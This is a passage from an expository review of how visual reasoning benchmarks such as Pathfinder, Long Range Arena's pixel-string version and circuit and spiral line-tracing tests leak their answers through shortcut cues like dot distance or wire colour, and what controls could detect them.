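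Other experiments also suggest that training order has a limited effect. Malhotra and colleagues used a ResNet-50 specially trained to favour shape. When they made another cue more predictive than shape, the network switched to that cue, even with 49 of its 50 layers frozen. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks to output both an easy and a difficult feature. Teaching the difficult feature first narrowed the gap in how strongly the networks represented the two, but the easy one still dominated.

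Scimeca and colleagues provide a possible explanation. They took networks that relied on shape, size or orientation, shifted their weights by varying amounts, and retrained them on pictures in which every cue indicated the same label. After small shifts the networks tended to keep their original cue, but after larger ones they came to rely more on colour. Early training may help by placing a network near a solution that uses the intended rule, but further training can still move it away from that solution.

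To train a network on random textures first, the researcher behind a synthetic benchmark has to know that texture is the leak and be able to generate pictures without it. Anyone who can do that could instead use those pictures throughout training and testing. Changing the training order is more useful when the later training pictures can't be changed, as with an existing collection of photographs.

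Even with a new training order, the benchmark's own score does not show whether a network relies on shape or texture. The small convolutional network scored slightly higher on matched pictures when it followed the texture than when it mostly used shape, so ranking by that score would wrongly put the texture-following version first. Adding a few counterexamples to the generator only partly solves this. If 5% of the pictures break the pairing, a network may have enough counterexamples to learn the rule, but one that uses only the cue will still score 95% on a test drawn in the same way. In the test pictures, the cue must predict the answer no better than chance, whatever the training pictures contain.

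Repairing the generator removes only the cues the designer knows about. For example, matching the number of black squares in two patches still leaves differences between their rows. Planted cues could help test how well controls detect unknown leaks. A designer could add a weak leak to a benchmark, one that allows 60% accuracy by itself on a two-class task, and then run the usual controls. If the controls miss it, then finding nothing in the original pictures is poor evidence that they contain no accidental leak of that size.

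## Following drawn lines, 2018 to 2026

Pathfinder is a line-following test whose designers tried to remove leaks in advance. Linsley, Kim and colleagues (2018), from the laboratory that built PSVRT, introduced it in *Learning long-range spatial dependencies with horizontal gated recurrent units*. The network has to decide whether a single dashed path joins two white dots. Images with and without a joining path contain the same kinds of lines, so a network can tell little from a short stretch of line, although the distance between the dots may still leak part of the answer. More recent line-following tests use models that have never trained on the benchmark, and a different kind of cue can leak the answer in these tests.

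### The same lines in both classes

Each Pathfinder picture is 150 pixels on a side and contains two dots and two long paths made of short white bars. In a connected picture, the dots mark the two ends of one path. In an unconnected picture, each path has a dot at one end. The generator then adds distractor paths, a third as long as the main ones, until the picture contains 150 bars.

This design removes the kind of local cue that revealed the closed outlines. Both classes have the same number of bars and free ends. In both, each dot is at the end of a long path, and two other long-path ends have no dot. If unconnected pictures had only one long path, one dot would have no path attached, and a network could use that as a cue. The generator also adds one bar to each path in turn, so that the shape of one path does not restrict the other.

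### The distance between the dots

Linsley and colleagues noticed that distance could also leak the answer. If the two paths could start anywhere, dots on different paths would tend to be farther apart than dots on the same path. The generator therefore keeps the paths close together by starting them at opposite points of an invisible circle.

This makes the distances more similar, but it probably doesn't make them equal. Suppose that the starting points are a distance s apart, and that each path ends in a random direction from its start, at an average squared distance of D². The squared distance between the dots in a connected picture is then D² on average. In an unconnected picture, each dot can be at either end of its path. The average is s² if both dots are at the starting points, s² + D² if one is, and s² + 2D² if neither is. If all four combinations are equally common, the overall average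 is

s² + D²,

which is larger than D² whatever the size of the circle. The edges of the picture and the rule that paths may not touch would change the exact figures. But two dots that are farther apart than the length of a path can never be connected, so at least the largest distances give away the answer.

Nobody seems to have measured this leak or reported any other in Pathfinder. A simple control would be to erase all the paths and train a network on the dots alone, much like the answers-only baseline for matrix puzzles. If the network scored above 50%, the generator could discard pictures until both classes had the same mix of distances.

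Some indirect evidence suggests that the distance between the dots is a weak cue or hard to use. In *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels*, Veerabadran, Ravishankar and colleagues (2023) trained several networks on 2.1 million Pathfinder pictures, and a 30-layer ResNet did not learn the task. If the cue were easy to use and reliable, that network should have learned to use it, though another network might still have done so.

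A related test may have a more obvious leak. In *Learning compact generalizable neural representations supporting perceptual grouping*, Veerabadran and de Sa (2020) put one path in each quarter of the picture, three with 12 segments and one with 18, and coloured one segment red. The network has to decide whether the red segment belongs to the long path. It could do this without following any path, by judging how much white is in the red segment's quarter, unless the short background paths even out the amount of white across the quarters.

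### Longer paths

Linsley and colleagues made three sets of a million pictures each, with paths of 6, 9 and 14 bars. Convolutional networks with one main layer learned the 6-bar paths but stayed at chance on the others. Most networks with three layers also learned the 9-bar paths. Among the five-layer networks, only the one with the largest filters came close to solving the 14-bar set. Of three ResNets with 18, 50 and 152 layers, only the deepest solved all three sets.

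The researchers' own network applies one main layer repeatedly, so activity can spread from each position to its neighbours. It was almost perfect at every length, with about a thousandth as many weights as the 152-layer ResNet. It needed four repetitions for paths of 6 bars, six for 9 and eight for 14. A network that works its way along a path should need more repetitions for longer paths, but there is no obvious reason why a network that judges the distance between two dots would.

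The ResNet's success also shows that repetition is not necessary. Three networks designed to label every pixel of a picture solved the task without it too, though they needed at least 200 times as many weights as the repeating network.

Paths longer than those in training are a harder test of whether a network has learned to follow a line. Veerabadran and colleagues trained networks that set their own number of repetitions on paths of 9, 14 and 18 segments. The best network scored 93% on 21 segments and 86% on 24, and it used more repetitions on these longer paths. The same generator drew these pictures, so the dots' positions could still have helped. But longer paths change the typical distances, which would have made a fixed cut-off learned in training less reliable.

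Madan, Haresh and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast in *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning*. In one of their tasks, arrows connect a series of switches, and the network has to follow the arrows and update a number at each switch. A model that received the whole picture at once and was trained on series of 2 to 10 switches did well on new pictures with that many switches, but its accuracy fell sharply on 11 to 20. A recurrent network that moved a small window from switch to switch stayed accurate on the longer series.

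On a simpler task without arrows, the researchers let the repeating network see the whole picture, and it too got worse on longer series, so repetition alone was not enough to prevent the decline. Limiting what a network can see at each step may prevent some shortcuts that the generator leaves open, but in this experiment they also showed the network where to look during training.

### Pathfinder as a string of pixels

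Many published Pathfinder scores come from a version in *Long Range Arena* (2020), a set of tests for networks that process long sequences. This version shrinks each picture to 32 by 32 pixels and presents it as a string of 1,024 values, row by row. The scores are not always comparable. According to a footnote in *Recasting Self-Attention with Holographic Reduced Representations* (2023), the original results are for a hard set of pictures, but the published code uses an easy set by default.

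Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025) tested how much of this version a network can solve from local information. In *On the locality bias and results in the Long Range Arena*, they trained six-layer convolutional networks whose filters covered between 5 and 61 neighbouring values in the string. Accuracy was between 51% and 52% with filters of up to 31 values, and rose to 72% with filters of 61.

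A filter of 31 values reaches 15 positions in each direction, so six layers reach 90 positions, or just under three rows up and down. If the bars contained a strong cue like the short segments in the closed outlines, a network with this reach would probably have found it. For comparison, the same method with filters of five values scored 89% on a film-review task from the same collection.

The 72% score is harder to interpret. Filters of 61 values reach between five and six rows up and down, which may be enough to follow some of the shorter or flatter paths. If the network solved 44% of the pictures this way and guessed the rest, it would score 72%. It could also have used a cue that spans several rows.

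In the original tests, a transformer that received the whole string scored 71%, about the same as this local network. Miralles-González and colleagues later reached 96% with a transformer by changing how it represents positions and adding easier pictures to its training set. Without the added pictures, the modified transformer scored 67%. So, as with the chessboards, a poor score may be due to the training rather than the network's design.

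### Cues that work without training

A vision-language model receives pictures and text and answers in text. Companies train these models on huge datasets, and researchers then test them on a benchmark without training them on it, so the leaks that matter differ from those that matter for a network trained on the benchmark.

Suppose a guesser could classify 60% of the pictures in a two-class test correctly from the distance between two dots. Even someone who already suspected this cue would need about a hundred labelled pictures to be reasonably sure that it works. A model that gets only the instructions and one or two examples cannot discover it. However, the model can immediately use a cue that ordinary knowledge suggests, such as a wire having the same colour at both ends.

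Statistical leaks matter again when someone trains a model on the benchmark's pictures, as Brown and colleagues did with questions about rooms. Test pictures that repeat training pictures are a further risk. In *Visual Marking as a Native Reasoning Capability for Multimodal LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that 206 of the 210 test pictures in KLAL, an earlier line-tracing set, redraw graphs from its training pictures. Of its 1,048 test questions, 707 repeat a training question with the same answer. A model could score at least 67% just by memorising those answers. Liu and colleagues replaced the set with a new one.

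### Three ways to colour the wires

In *VLMs have Tunnel Vision*, Berman and Deng (2025) built a test around the colour cue. Each picture shows a circuit board with numbered ports, 4 to 10 components, and wires between them. The model has to name the component at the other end of a given wire. In the standard version, each wire's colour is chosen at random from five. In a second version, every wire has its own colour, and in a third, all the wires in a picture have the same colour.

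Berman and Deng point out that a model could pick any component whose wire has the right colour. They don't calculate how well this would work, but it is easy to estimate. If there are n components with one wire each, the strategy succeeds with probability

5(1 − 0.8ⁿ)/n.

This is 74% for 4 components and 45% for 10. Averaged over all the sizes, it gives:

| Wire colours | Random guessing | Matching colours |
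|---|---|---|
| All the same | 16% | 16% |
| Five colours at random | 16% | 58% |
| All different | 16% | 100% |

(Berman and Deng give the chance level as 14.3%, which is right for 7 components, the average number. But guessing succeeds more often in pictures with few components, which raises the overall figure to 15.7%.)

A model could therefore get more than half of the standard pictures right without following any wires. One person scored 99.5% on the standard version. When all the wires had the same colour, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 27%. All but one model did better when every wire had a different colour than on the standard version.

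Berman and Deng also checked whether models made more errors when a wire was longer or crossed more of the other wires, as one would expect if they were tracing it. For o4-mini, each crossing roughly halved the odds of a correct answer when all the wires looked alike, but crossings made no clear difference when every wire had its own colour. This is consistent with a model that traces badly and uses colour when it can. For most of the weaker models, crossings had no clear effect in any version.

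The effect of length is less informative. Berman and Deng measured length as the straight-line distance between the port and the component, and most models did worse as it increased. A model that simply named a component near the port would show the same pattern. The researchers concluded that most models could not trace lines, and that the evidence on the best three was inconclusive.

### Lines that run close together

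Tracing a wire through crossings requires several abilities, so in *VLMs Trace Without Tracking*, Hong, Kim and colleagues (2026) simplified the circuit task to test whether models could follow a line at all. They removed crossings, overlaps and meaningful labels, and placed coloured dots along each wire. The model has to list the dots in order from the port to the component. An answer is correct only if the whole list is right, so guessing the final component is not enough.

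Hong and colleagues tested six large models. Gemini3-Flash scored highest, at 76.7%, while GPT-5.4 scored 51.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 12.5%. Between 40% and 54% of each model's errors were jumps, in which the model started on the right wire and then switched to a neighbouring one.

To study these jumps, the researchers drew a single spiral with eight dots of different colours. They kept the length of the line, its thickness and the number of dots the same, and added turns so that neighbouring parts of the line moved closer together. These are the shares of complete lists that were correct:

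| | Widely spaced turns | Closely spaced turns |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Gemini3-Flash | 96.0% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.7% | 20.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 8.7% |

Scoring whole lists makes the decline look steeper than it is for each dot. If GPT-5.4 has the same chance of getting each of the eight dots right, its scores correspond to about 99% accuracy per dot on the loose spirals and 82% on the tight ones. Doubling the resolution barely helped, so limited visual detail does not seem to be the main cause of the decline.

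Hong and colleagues also examined a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, whose internal activity they could record. It followed a line correctly every time when no other line was close, 98% of the time with one neighbouring line, and 28% of the time with two. They then trained a simple classifier to identify dot colours from the model's activity at the position of one dot. The classifier could always identify the colour of that dot, but its accuracy on the next dot along the line fell from 57% with no neighbouring lines to 37% with two. The information about where the line continued was therefore already weaker in the part of the model that processes the picture.

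All these scores are for models from mid-2026 or earlier, so they are not a guide to what the newest models can do.

### Sorting the dots instead of following the line

Hong and colleagues could also read the models' reasoning. On loose spirals, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3 mostly described the line from one dot to the next. On tight spirals, GPT-5.4 divided the figure into rings and tried to work out how they connected. Kimi-K3 estimated the centre of the spiral and sorted the dots by their distance from it.

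The researchers treat these strategies as signs that the models cannot trace reliably, but the strategies also reveal a leak in the task. On a regular spiral that starts at the centre, each dot is farther from the centre than the one before it, so sorting the dots by that distance gives the right order as long as the measurements are accurate. The model doesn't need thousands of examples to discover this, because it follows from the definition of a spiral.

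The drop in accuracy on tight spirals doesn't show which method a model used, because both methods become harder. If the length of the line stays the same, doubling the number of turns halves the spiral's radius, so the dots' distances from the centre also get closer together. In one example, Kimi-K3 estimated these distances as 96 for the yellow dot and 100 for the green one, so a small error would have reversed their order.

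This leak also makes the effect of reasoning harder to interpret. GPT-5.4 scored 20.3% without extended reasoning. When Hong and colleagues let it reason at length, it gained 55.5 percentage points on the tight spirals, which would bring it to about 76%. But its reasoning was nearly seven times as long as on the loose spirals, and much of it was about geometry, so some of the improvement may come from better calculation rather than better tracing. The other models mostly gained little.

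A designer could remove the leak by drawing a line that winds in to the centre and then back out between its own turns. Distance from the centre would fall and then rise along the line, so sorting by distance would mix dots from the two halves.

The dots provide another cue, because a model could ignore the line and always move to the nearest dot it has not yet listed. On a loose spiral, the nearest dot is usually the next one along the line, but on a tight spiral it is often on the neighbouring turn. This strategy would produce the kind of jump that Hong and colleagues observed. However, they also found that replacing neighbouring lines with other shapes gave almost the same accuracy as having no neighbours, which counts against this explanation if the shapes also had dots on them. A more direct control would be to erase the line and ask for the same list, since any model that still did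 well would not have needed the line.

Instructions on how to trace did not help the models much. Hong and colleagues wrote step-by-step instructions and also asked each model to write its own. The models' instructions were sensible and similar to the human ones, but on tight spirals the models still switched to reconstructing the whole figure.

Models behaved similarly on more realistic pictures. On photographs of tangled cables, they jumped to neighbouring cables, and on metro maps they narrowed down the possible station names instead of following the coloured line. Station names are a particularly strong cue because a model may have learned from text which stations a line serves and could then answer without looking at the map. Inventing the map and its station names would remove this cue.

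Liu and colleagues trained a model to mark which parts of the picture the line passes through, then answer using both the marks and the picture. Without the marks, its performance fell to about the level of a model without this method. When the researchers supplied correct marks, it answered 99.8% of the line-tracing questions correctly, so its errors with its own marks came almost entirely from finding the line's path rather than from identifying where a marked line ends.
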